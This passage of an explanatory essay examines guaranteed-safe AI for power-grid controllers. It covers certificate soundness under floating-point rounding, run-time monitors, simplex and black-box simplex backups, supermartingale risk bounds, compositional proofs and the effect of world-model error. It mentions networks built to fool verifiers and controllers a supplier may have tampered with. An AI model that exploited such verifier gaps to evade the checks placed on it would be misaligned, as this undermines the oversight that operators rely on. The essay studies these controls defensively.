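A certificate is about a mathematical function, but power stations would receive their commands from a program on a computer, and somebody could install the wrong file. Ammann observes that people who didn't produce a verification need good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in front of them. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which changes if any weight changes, deals with the simplest version of this problem.

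But identical weights can compute different functions on different machines. In theory a neural network works with exact real numbers, but computers round, so the result depends on the order of the operations. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Processors that run many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

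Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can bound the ideal network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on features of the machine, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and these misled every verifier they tested. Their experiments used only classifiers, but controllers have the same problem because it arises even when a computer adds up a list of numbers. More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't solve it, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible remedy. It can keep the rounding error within a known limit, so a proof about the grid could allow for the largest possible error in each command.

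For an honestly trained controller, the discrepancies will usually be tiny. But the workflow is meant to work for untrusted controllers, including any that a hostile supplier has tampered with. It is therefore surprising that Dalrymple made it only a stretch goal to turn a verified network into a program with high assurance that it computes exactly the verified function. Without that assurance, the certificate may not apply to the controller that is deployed.

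A gatekeeper would also have to check the hardware, because attackers have already broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a remedy from Tegmark and Omohundro that builds up from simple components. Each sensor, memory chip and processor would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and a protocol would reveal any failure or tampering. Sensors matter as much as processors because if a frequency meter sticks at 50 hertz, a verified controller will do nothing while the real frequency falls.

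### The decision to deploy

If the verification succeeds, a gatekeeper receives an estimate of how likely the system is to violate its safety specification. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview about the framework on The Cognitive Revolution, Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the position paper, imagined a verified estimate of one in a million for an AI system that plans power infrastructure. Before accepting that figure, the gatekeeper would have to check whether it applies per plan, per day or per year, which harms the specification omits, and which assumptions are supported only by expert judgment. Whether a one in a million chance is an acceptable risk is a separate question.

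Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it has passed verification again. A certificate that covers a power grid for one day can use that day's weather forecast and the list of stations down for maintenance, and it has to account for far fewer possible futures than a certificate for ten years.

In the first version of the thesis, deliberation about risks was part of the machine-learning strand, which a single organisation would carry out largely in private. In the revised version, Dalrymple moved this deliberation to the tooling strand and planned to fund several academic groups to study it openly. That seems sensible, because otherwise the organisation that trained the controllers would also have designed the process for approving them.

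### Watching for a grid that leaves the model

Since the grid may behave differently from the model after deployment, Dalrymple also wants monitoring at run time. Software would compare incoming measurements with the world model, especially with the assumptions the safety proof relies on. For example, if the proof assumes that demand never rises by more than 500 megawatts in a minute, and it rises by 700, the certificate no longer applies.

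*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives such monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. The monitor sits between the controller and the equipment, and can veto a command and trigger a safe fallback. A veto works well against bad commands because they haven't taken effect yet. Departures from the model are harder to handle because they become visible only through their physical effects, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains. For example, if demand rises in a way the model treats as impossible, the frequency is already falling by the time the monitor detects it.

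Wrong probabilities are even harder to detect. Suppose the model assumes that a line fails once in 1,000 days on average, but it actually fails once in 100. Under the model, the line has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in the first 100 days, so a first failure in that period is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. Meanwhile, the controller has been relying on a line that is ten times as likely to fail on any given day as the proof assumed.

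### Backup controllers and black-box simplex

An alarm is useful only if there is a safe way to respond to it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, and the same is true of a power grid's controller. They therefore call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

The classic design is the simplex architecture, which has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified backup, and a decision module that switches between them. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied it to a small local grid in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. Their main controller was a neural network that regulated voltage, and the backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that responds in proportion to deviations. They proved the backup safe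 with a barrier certificate, a function of the grid's state that is positive only where the backup can keep the voltage within limits.

Before each command, the decision module predicts the value of this function at the end of the control period and subtracts the largest possible error in the prediction. It switches to the backup if the result is zero or less, or if the grid is too close to its operating limits for the prediction to be reliable. The rule for switching back is only a heuristic, which is acceptable because a mistake there can't make the grid unsafe. Damare and colleagues report that the design kept the grid safe even when they attacked the neural controller. They tested it in a simulator with at most three energy sources, far fewer than a national grid has.

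Larger systems may have no backup that anyone can verify in advance. For these, Dalrymple pointed to the "black-box simplex" design, in which a verifier has to certify before every action that a backup would still very likely be able to recover afterwards. If certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. In the original design, by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, the backup controller needs no verification at all and may even be wrong. Safety rests on a stored plan. On the grid, with a new command every four seconds, it would work like this:

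1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a complete plan, which starts with that command and ends in a condition that the grid can safely stay in.
3. The decision module checks the plan against the world model, for every disturbance that the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and sends its first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module sends the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

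The safety proof is by induction. The operator starts with a plan that is safe from the initial state. Suppose that, at some step, the stored plan is safe from the current state. A new plan can replace it only by passing the check, so the stored plan is still safe after any replacement. The module then carries out the plan's first command. The rest of the plan is safe from whichever state results, because the check covered every disturbance, so there is a safe plan at the next step and at every step after that. The proof assumes that the decision module is correct and the model is accurate, but nothing about either controller.

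A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second one, which states that the main controller keeps full control if it never proposes an unrecoverable command and the other two parts perform optimally. They also tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. With three aircraft, an existing collision-avoidance system based on neural networks let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-box simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. It also handled fifteen aircraft, a system with 240 variables. However, the simulated model had no random disturbances. For uncertain systems, the module has to compute all the states the system might reach, which Mehmood and colleagues consider currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

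A power grid poses two more difficulties. No fixed setting of the power stations stays safe indefinitely, because demand keeps changing, whereas a car can pull over and an aircraft can fly in circles. The stored plan would therefore have to end by handing over to a controller that reacts to changes, such as a droop controller, which somebody would still have to verify.

The other difficulty is that small risks add up over many steps. Mehmood and colleagues guarantee safety against every disturbance in a set, whereas Dalrymple's version asks only that recovery be "very likely", so each command can carry some risk. At one command every four seconds, the controller sends 21,600 commands a day. If the verifier simply adds up the risks, keeping the daily total below one in ten thousand means limiting the risk of each command to about one in 200 million.

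More recent work also moves verification to run time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking learned certificates on the fly, which black-box simplex doesn't use. Ammann's thesis has room for all these designs, since it describes systems in which the main controller, the monitor and the backup receive a certificate together, as one unit. The conditions for the grid then divide as follows:

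| Condition | Who or what can settle it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate proves the bound for this model, specification and controller | Machine: the proof checker | Rejection, or nothing at all if the checker has a bug |
| The installed weights are the verified ones | Machine: a comparison of fingerprints | A mismatch before start-up |
| Rounding stays within the margin that the proof allows | Machine, if the proof covers the arithmetic of the deployed computer | Different commands from identical readings |
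| Every command leaves a safe way back | Machine, during operation and relative to the world model | A switch to the backup |
| Sensors and processors work as specified | Partly machine, through tamper detection; people judge the remaining risk | Conflicting readings, or an accident |
| Measurements fit the world model | Partly machine; people judge whether odd data mean a wrong model | An alarm, often after the event has begun |
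| The family I includes every plausible environment | Human judgement | An event that nobody listed |
| Failure rates and claims of independence are right | Human judgement, based on data | Too many failures, perhaps only after years |
| The specification covers the harms that matter | Human judgement | People come to harm while every check passes |
| The bound and the period of deployment are acceptable | Human judgement | Public objection, before or after an accident |

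## How can an upper bound on risk be proved?

A grid controller sends thousands of commands a day, and chance can produce more possible futures than any computer could list, so a proof can't check them one by one. The usual method is to find a function that gives every state a danger score, and to show that the score doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. Checking a single step from each state is enough to prove a bound on risk for the whole future.

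### The supermartingale certificate

Call the function B, and suppose that for a given controller and world model:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most p in every state where the system may start.
- B doesn't rise on average: from any state that isn't unsafe, its expected value after one step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most p. Probability theorists call a process that doesn't rise on average a supermartingale, so B is a supermartingale certificate. The result follows from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, and the derivation takes only a few lines:

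1. Follow B along a trajectory, and freeze its value once the system enters an unsafe state. Call the value after t steps Mₜ.
2. Mₜ starts at p or less and doesn't rise on average, so E[Mₜ] ≤ p for every t.
3. Mₜ is at least 1 if the system has reached an unsafe state by step t, and at least 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore at least the probability of the former: P(unsafe by step t) ≤ E[Mₜ].
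4. Together, P(unsafe by step t) ≤ p. Since this holds for every t, however large, the probability of *ever* reaching an unsafe state is also at most p.

The same argument works under Knightian uncertainty. If the world model lists several possible distributions for the next state, B must not rise on average under any of them. The bound p then holds even if the worst distribution applies at every step.

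Engineers have long used a similar tool, the Lyapunov function, for systems without randomness. It behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. Random disturbances can sometimes push any such function up, so the value of a supermartingale certificate only has to not rise on average. Control engineers also call it a stochastic barrier certificate. The barrier certificate that Damare and colleagues used for their microgrid did not involve probabilities.

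### A reserve that must not run out

Suppose a grid has a reserve of x units of stored energy. At each step the reserve gains one unit with probability 0.8 and loses one with probability 0.2. An empty reserve is unsafe, and the operator wants the risk of ever running out to stay below 10⁻⁴.

Try B(x) = 4⁻ˣ. It is always positive, and it equals 1 when the reserve is empty. Its expected value after one step is

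0.8 × 4⁻⁽ˣ⁺¹⁾ + 0.2 × 4⁻⁽ˣ⁻¹⁾ = 4⁻ˣ × (0.2 + 0.8) = 4⁻ˣ

so it doesn't rise on average. If the operator starts with 7 units, the risk is at most 4⁻⁷ = 1/16,384, or about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is under the limit. Six units would not be enough, because 4⁻⁶ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The certificate uses 4 because a gain is four times as likely as a loss. With B(x) = 5⁻ˣ, the expected value would rise by 16% at each step, so a checker would reject the certificate. B(x) = 2⁻ˣ is valid, since it falls by 20% on average, but it only proves that the risk from 7 units is at most 1/128. Because this bound is loose, an operator who knew no better certificate would have to start with 14 units instead of 7. Here 4⁻ˣ is the exact probability of running out, so no smaller upper bound is possible.

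But real batteries have a limited capacity. Suppose this one holds 10 units and can't gain any more when full. From a full battery, the expected value of 4⁻ˣ after one step is 1.6 times its current value, so the proof fails. No other function would work either, because a run of losses will eventually empty the battery. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that the supermartingale condition assumes a stable system, and that a suitable function may not exist in general.

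The usual remedy is to let the expected value of B rise by up to a small constant c at each step, and to claim a bound only for a limited time. The derivation above then gives a risk of at most p + cT over T steps. For the battery with 10 units of capacity, c is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound stays under 10⁻⁴ for 68 steps. With 20 units of capacity, it stays under 10⁻⁴ for about 71 million steps. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) proposes a more flexible approach that allows limited rises at intermediate steps but keeps a supermartingale condition for other steps. Time-limited bounds suit Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion that systems should be deployed for fixed periods.

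### Finding B when the controller is a neural network

For the reserve, a little algebra is enough to find B. It is much harder to guess a formula for a neural controller that acts on a continuous range of voltages and frequencies. Older methods searched among polynomials, but these methods only work for systems whose own equations are polynomial. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, used a second neural network to represent the certificate. The search for it is a loop:

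1. Engineers train a controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, without any guarantee.
2. A learning program trains the second network so that it meets the conditions for a certificate at a sample of states.
3. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If it finds states that violate a condition, it returns them as counterexamples. The learning program adds them to the training data and adjusts the certificate, and where necessary the controller too.

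The loop ends when no violations remain or time runs out. Only the verifier's last pass provides the proof, because a network can meet the conditions at a million states sampled in training and still fail between them.

That pass has to cover infinitely many states. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) divide the state space into rectangular cells and do the main calculation only at the centre of each cell. They extend the result to the rest of the cell using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can change per unit of distance.

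Suppose that the expected next value of B from the centre of a cell is 0.05 lower than the lowest value B takes anywhere in the cell, and that moving the starting state by one unit changes this expected value by at most 10. If the cell extends 0.01 units from its centre, the expected value could be 0.1 higher elsewhere in the cell, so the check fails. If the cell extends 0.004 units, the expected value can be at most 0.04 higher, so B falls on average from every state in the cell.

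A failed check may therefore mean that B is wrong, or just that the cell is too large. Badings and colleagues' verifier splits a cell only if it calculates that smaller cells could help. It also divides the random disturbances into pieces, takes the highest value B could reach in each piece, and weights it by the probability of that piece. This may overestimate the expected value but can't underestimate it, so the bound stays sound.

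Other verifiers do not use a grid of cells. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes certificates that a neural network learns from samples and an SMT solver then checks. The solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas, searches for a state that violates a condition. If it proves that there is none, the condition holds everywhere. Abate also co-wrote the position paper. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) uses a similar approach to check whether every run of a hardware design meets a specification, rather than how probable a violation is. It reports better performance than the leading academic and commercial tools on a set of standard designs.

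A verifier that computes bounds for two neural networks over millions of cells is much more complex than the few hundred lines of code that can check a formal proof. A bug or careless rounding could make it accept a false certificate. To keep the trusted part small, either the verifier would have to produce a formal proof of its result that a separate proof checker can confirm, or someone would have to prove the verifier itself correct.

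### Reaching a goal as well as avoiding harm

Sometimes a system must reach a goal as well as avoid harm. After a power station fails, for example, the operator wants the grid to return to its normal frequency without a blackout. A reach-avoid supermartingale, which Žikelić and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gives a lower bound ρ on the probability that a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state.

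Here the certificate is a function V that is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states. For ρ = 99.99%, V must be at least 10,000 in unsafe states. Dividing V by 10,000 turns it into a function like B, with p = 10⁻⁴. V must also *fall* on average by at least some fixed amount ε at each step, until the system reaches the target or V reaches its unsafe level. Since V starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, this takes at most 1/ε steps on average, or 100 steps if ε is 0.01.

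Such certificates are hard to check when the risk limit is strict. If the starting states and the unsafe states are one unit apart, V has to rise from 1 to 10,000 over that distance. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 9,999, and the cells have to be tiny. Badings and colleagues instead train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 9.2. They report verifying success probabilities as high as 99.9999%, a risk bound of one in a million within the model.

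*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) gives a tighter bound from the same kind of certificate. If the system can move only a limited distance per step, it needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state. The certificate's value shrinks on average by a factor γ at each of those steps, so the risk is at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ, where λ is the value of V that marks unsafe states. In the paper's example with λ = 100, this raises the proven success probability from 99% to 99.87%.

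### Why more variables cost so much

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and ten give 10²⁰. In Badings and colleagues' method, the cells must also become narrower as variables are added, because small deviations in many variables add up to a large distance. If two variables need 100 intervals each, ten variables need 500 each for the same precision, or about 10²⁷ cells in total. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would take about 31 billion years to check them all.

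Splitting only the difficult cells saves a lot of work, but the work still grows steeply with the size of the problem. SMT solvers don't need cells, but their worst-case running time grows steeply too. A national electricity grid has thousands of variables, so nobody can expect to verify it in one piece.

### Dividing a task into stages

One way to keep certification manageable for a long task is to split the task into stages and certify each one. Žikelić and colleagues' 2023 algorithm represents a task as a graph whose edges are smaller reach-avoid tasks. It looks for a controller and a certificate for each edge it needs, then for a path on which the product of the proven success probabilities is high enough.

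They tested the compositional algorithm in a simulated square of nine rooms, where an agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one without touching the walls, despite random noise in its movements. The algorithm found a route in three stages, with proven success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Their product is about 33%, so the risk bound for the whole journey is about 67%. That is far too high for any safety purpose, but the direct method from 2022 couldn't prove any bound for the whole journey. The algorithm also tried a simpler route through another corner room and couldn't verify it, so a person who chose that route by hand would have had no proven bound.

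Multiplying the probabilities here doesn't assume that failures are independent, unlike the multiplication in a fault tree. The certificate for the second stage holds from *every* state in which the first stage may end successfully, however the agent got there. The permitted risk must still be divided among the stages, so to keep the total below 10⁻⁴, each of three equal stages may fail with a probability of only about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

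### Dividing a system into components

A grid also consists of parts that run at the same time. Suppose it has ten components with two state variables each. If each variable is divided into 100 intervals, the whole system has 10⁴⁰ cells. If engineers can check each component separately, allowing for one input from its neighbours, they need ten checks of a million cells each.

No component is safe in every environment, so each separate proof needs assumptions about the others. A battery may be safe only if the voltage at its terminals stays within limits. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an approach that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in the 1980s, engineers state what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. They then prove two things about it:

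- If its state is safe and its inputs meet the assumption, its next state is also safe.
- Whenever its state is safe, its outputs meet the guarantee.

Finally, they check that the components' guarantees, together with any assumptions about the outside world, imply everything the components assume. The battery and the power station can rely on each other without circular reasoning, because the guarantees concern the present and the conclusion concerns the next step. If every component starts in a safe state, they all stay safe at every later step.

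The ARIA-funded paper *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) develops a general algebra for such proofs. One rule combines certified components through a certified wiring diagram. Another transfers a certificate from a simplified model to a detailed one, provided the simplified model faithfully reproduces the detailed one's behaviour. This could greatly reduce the checking needed, since the simplified model may have far fewer variables.

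Risk bounds require component certificates that contain numbers, and these are harder to combine. Capucci and Myers treat one such case, Lyapunov functions for differential equations, where the rule for combining them works only if each component is stable enough to absorb disturbances from the others. They leave supermartingale certificates for future work, so their algebra doesn't yet combine the components' risk bounds into one for the whole system.

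Others have combined probabilistic certificates under more specific conditions. *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (2021) builds a barrier certificate for a network of random systems from certificates for its parts, and derives risk bounds for a limited time. It draws on small-gain theory, which requires that a disturbance doesn't grow as it travels round a loop of components. For a power grid, this is likely to be hardest to prove in the situations that matter most, because in a cascading blackout each failure overloads the remaining lines and causes more failures.

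An engineer can write down a battery's guarantees, but it is much harder to specify what an AI component should do for every possible input, such as every photograph given to a network that recognises damaged power lines. Dalrymple and colleagues call this the problem of compositional verification "without compositional specifications". They point to techniques that automatically infer suitable assumptions and guarantees from a requirement on the whole system.

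### Exact answers for finite models

If a model has a finite number of states, a computer can calculate the worst-case risk directly instead of searching for a certificate. This method, called probabilistic model checking, also works when transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals.

Suppose a grid is in a strained condition. In each minute, it suffers a blackout with a probability between 0.01% and 0.02%, and it returns to normal with a probability between 40% and 60%. Otherwise it remains strained. What is the probability of a blackout before it returns to normal? In the worst case, blackouts are as likely as the intervals permit and recovery is as unlikely as they permit. The grid then stays strained with a probability of 59.98%, and the risk v satisfies

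v = 0.0002 + 0.5998 × v, so v = 0.0002 / 0.4002 ≈ 0.05%

In the best case, the same calculation gives about 0.017%. For larger models, a program repeats this calculation for all states until the values converge. Intervals are another way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty in the 2024 formula, because each step is random but the bound must hold for every set of probabilities within the intervals.

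The result also gives a supermartingale certificate B, which is 1 for a blackout, v for the strained condition and 0 for normal operation, and which meets all the conditions with p = v. This is the best possible certificate for this model, because some choice of probabilities within the intervals produces a risk of v. A neural certificate isn't guaranteed to be the best possible, and its bound may be many times higher than the true risk. Model checking also identifies the worst-case probabilities, so engineers can see where better data would lower the bound.

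But the number of states quickly becomes unmanageable. A model that only records whether each of 300 power lines is working has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Continuous quantities such as voltage must be divided into cells, and the intervals must be wide enough to cover every point in a cell. Žikelić and colleagues observed in 2022 that most existing methods for controlling random systems used finite approximations of this kind. The error accumulates with each step, so longer periods require more states, and these methods are limited to fixed periods. A supermartingale certificate, if one exists, can cover an unlimited future.

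### Levels 8, 9 and 10

The position paper's scale for verifiers starts at level 0, with no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 3 use increasingly systematic tests. At levels 4 and 5, an automated tool looks for inputs that make the system fail, and at level 5 it may also look at the system's internal states. A level 6 verifier would eventually cover every input if it ran forever. Level 7 combines this with a search that starts where failure seems most likely.

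**Level 8** adds a formula for coverage after a finite run. Suppose a program has tested 99% of the grid's possible states and found no problem. The risk could still be above 1%, because the untested states might be ones the grid enters every cold evening. To turn coverage into a risk bound, somebody also has to limit how often the system enters the untested states.

**Level 9** requires a sound bound on the probability of failure itself. A supermartingale certificate qualifies once the verifier has confirmed its conditions in every cell. Model checking of a finite model also qualifies if the program makes no numerical errors. A certificate that has passed in only 99% of cells doesn't qualify, because the derivation from Ville's inequality requires that B not rise on average from any state the system can reach before harm occurs. Bounds with a time limit can also be level 9 if they state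 the limit.

**Level 10** also requires the proof to be short enough for people to understand and check. The proof for the unlimited reserve qualifies, since anyone who knows some algebra can verify 4⁻ˣ by hand, but a neural network with a list of a million cells is too long. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since a proof checker can establish that the theorem is true. But a readable proof also lets people see which assumptions to question, such as the assumption in the reserve example that gains are four times as likely as losses.

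## What is the bound worth if the world model is wrong?

The certificate 4⁻ˣ proved that a reserve of 7 units has at most a 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ chance of ever running out. It relied on the reserve losing a unit with probability 0.2 at each step. Suppose the engineers took that figure from a run of mild winters, and the real probability is 0.3. A gain is then only 7/3 times as likely as a loss, instead of four times, and the risk from 7 units is

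(3/7)⁷ ≈ 0.27%

This is some 43 times the certified figure and about 27 times the operator's limit of 10⁻⁴. The proof itself contains no mistake.

An operator who doesn't trust the figure of 0.2 can treat the loss probability as Knightian uncertainty and require the bound to hold for every value from 0.2 to 0.3. B(x) = (3/7)ˣ is a certificate for the whole range because its expected value stays level if the loss probability is 0.3 and falls if it is lower. This holds even if the probability changes within that range from one step to the next. But the reserve now has to start at 11 units, since (3/7)¹⁰ is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and (3/7)¹¹ is about 9.0 × 10⁻⁵. If 0.2 was right, the operator has bought four more units of storage than it needed.

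Covering a wider range of loss probabilities requires a much larger reserve. Covering every probability up to 0.4 takes 23 units, and covering every probability up to 0.45 takes 46. At 0.5, a reserve of any size will eventually run out.

The loose certificate from the earlier example, 2⁻ˣ, would have been more robust to the mistake than the tight one. It is valid for every loss probability up to one third, although it required the operator to start with 14 units, which looked wasteful. The tight certificate gave the exact risk in the model, so it left no slack for errors in the model.

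A range also covers only the errors inside it. If the real loss probability is 0.35, the risk with 11 units is about 0.11%, eleven times the limit. Other errors don't involve the loss probability. Suppose a software fault has a one-in-a-million chance per step of emptying the whole reserve at once. Over 10,000 steps, the risk from this fault alone is about 1%. Extra storage doesn't reduce that risk, and a wider range of loss probabilities would still leave it out.

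### Errors that strike now and then

A world model can also be right most of the time and fail occasionally, for example when a sensor freezes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this in a footnote. Suppose a verifier has proved that a controller will meet its specification for n steps, and at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most ε. The controller should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

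With ε = 10⁻⁴ and n = 10,000, this is about 37%. So even if a proof shows that harm is impossible in the model, and the model is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, the guaranteed chance of avoiding harm in reality is only about 37%. A grid controller that issues one command every four seconds reaches 10,000 steps in about eleven hours. For model error to add no more than 10⁻⁴ to the risk over that time, ε can be at most about 10⁻⁸. Such a model would be wrong about once in 13 years, so nobody could confirm its accuracy by watching for errors over a few months.

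The formula gives a lower limit, and the true figure may be much higher. It counts every error as a violation of the specification, although a slightly wrong demand forecast rarely causes a blackout. It is also too pessimistic about lasting errors. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that a spreadsheet gives the wrong capacity for a power line, and nothing else can be wrong, the model has a 99.99% chance of being right for as long as the controller runs.

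Deploying a system for short periods keeps n small, which helps with freezing sensors. It helps much less with a wrong line capacity, which can cause a blackout on the first day.

### When doubt about the model outweighs the bound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with lasting errors in a more general setting. They ask what a reader should believe if a scientific report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, the report gives the probability of the catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

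P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where the bar means "given" and ¬ means "not". Suppose the reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. P(X) is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

For a guaranteed-safe system, the certified bound takes the place of P(X | A). Suppose the bound is 10⁻⁴, there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters, and there is a 10% chance of harm if it is. The total is

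0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

This total is eleven times the certified figure, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A better proof that tightened the bound from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ would only reduce the total to about 1.0 × 10⁻³. A backup controller that prevented harm in nine out of ten cases where the model is wrong would reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, with no change to the proof.

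The 10% depends partly on the controller, because training pushes the controller towards whatever looks cheap and safe in the model. If the model overstates one line's capacity and using that line saves fuel, the controller will use it heavily. The error can then become the most likely cause of a blackout, even though it would hardly matter to a human operator, who treats all the lines with some suspicion.

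Nobody has measured how often world models of this kind are wrong, so the 1% is only an illustration. Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. One statistical model suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the same scrutiny as the top tier. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in about 88% of them. These are different kinds of work, and many of the errors were surely harmless, but 1% still seems optimistic for a world model assembled from thousands of patches.

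If the argument behind a risk estimate is flawed, the true risk could also be lower than the estimate, as Ord and colleagues agree in general. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it, so nearly any alternative raises the average. The possibility of a lower risk matters more for a certified bound, which can be many times higher than the true risk in the model.

They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model, or a mistake in the calculation. A trusted proof checker nearly eliminates mistakes in the calculation, which is valuable because long calculations are prone to error. For example, physicists once used an argument of about 30 steps to estimate the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider on Long Island, would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Their estimate was less than 2 ×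 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. If each step had just a 10⁻⁴ chance of a calculation or modelling error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the risk it estimated.

The flaw that later came to light in this case was one that no proof checker would have caught. The argument took the survival of the Earth and other bodies under cosmic rays as evidence of safety. In 2005, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. By then the collider had been running for five years. (Their corrected estimate was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the mistake was harmless as far as anyone knows.)

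The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and knew how much was at stake, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Readers should therefore be suspicious of very small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to a remark by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of an error in the reasoning must be far greater than that.

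Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the Geneva collider, co-written by Mangano, for having three layers of argument. The first is that any black holes would decay at once. The second is that if they didn't decay, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. The third is that if they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars shows that they would be harmless or grow too slowly to matter.

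Two teams could each build a world model of the grid, and the operator could deploy a controller only if it passes in both. If each model has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. But under Dalrymple's plan, copies of a frontier model would draft the world model. If both teams use the same frontier model and the same spreadsheets, their world models will share many errors. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software also applies here, because nobody can confirm independence at such low rates.

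### Six levels of world model

How much doubt is appropriate depends on how people built the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it were successful:

- **Level 0:** There is no world model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code.
- **Level 1:** The model is a trained simulator that nobody can read.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learning system generates causal models with probabilities. People can test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already written.
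- **Level 3:** Human experts have fully audited the causal models, which may still come from machine learning.
- **Level 4:** Someone has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** There is again no world model, but this time the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A sound abstraction may leave out detail as long as it still covers everything that could happen. If the physics allows a line to heat up by anything from 3 to 5 degrees in a minute, a coarse model that allows any rise up to 10 degrees is sound, but one that allows only a rise of exactly 4 degrees is not. Dalrymple and colleagues expect level 4 to require an immense amount of computation.

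Level 5 avoids model error completely, but its guarantees can only cover the controller's own inputs and outputs, because in some possible world the grid collapses whatever the controller does.

A single system can use models of different levels, such as very strong models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it. Wherever the proof uses the weaker models, the overall bound depends on them. The workflow for the grid, in which AI systems draft patches and people audit them, is meant to reach level 3. In that workflow, the chance that the model is wrong is mostly the chance that the auditors missed an error.

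### Has the problem only moved?

Ammann, who co-wrote the position paper, replied to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive. Both critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model.

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular software-testing tool, and likes formal verification for the problems it suits. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of the three-part design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather have developers do threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

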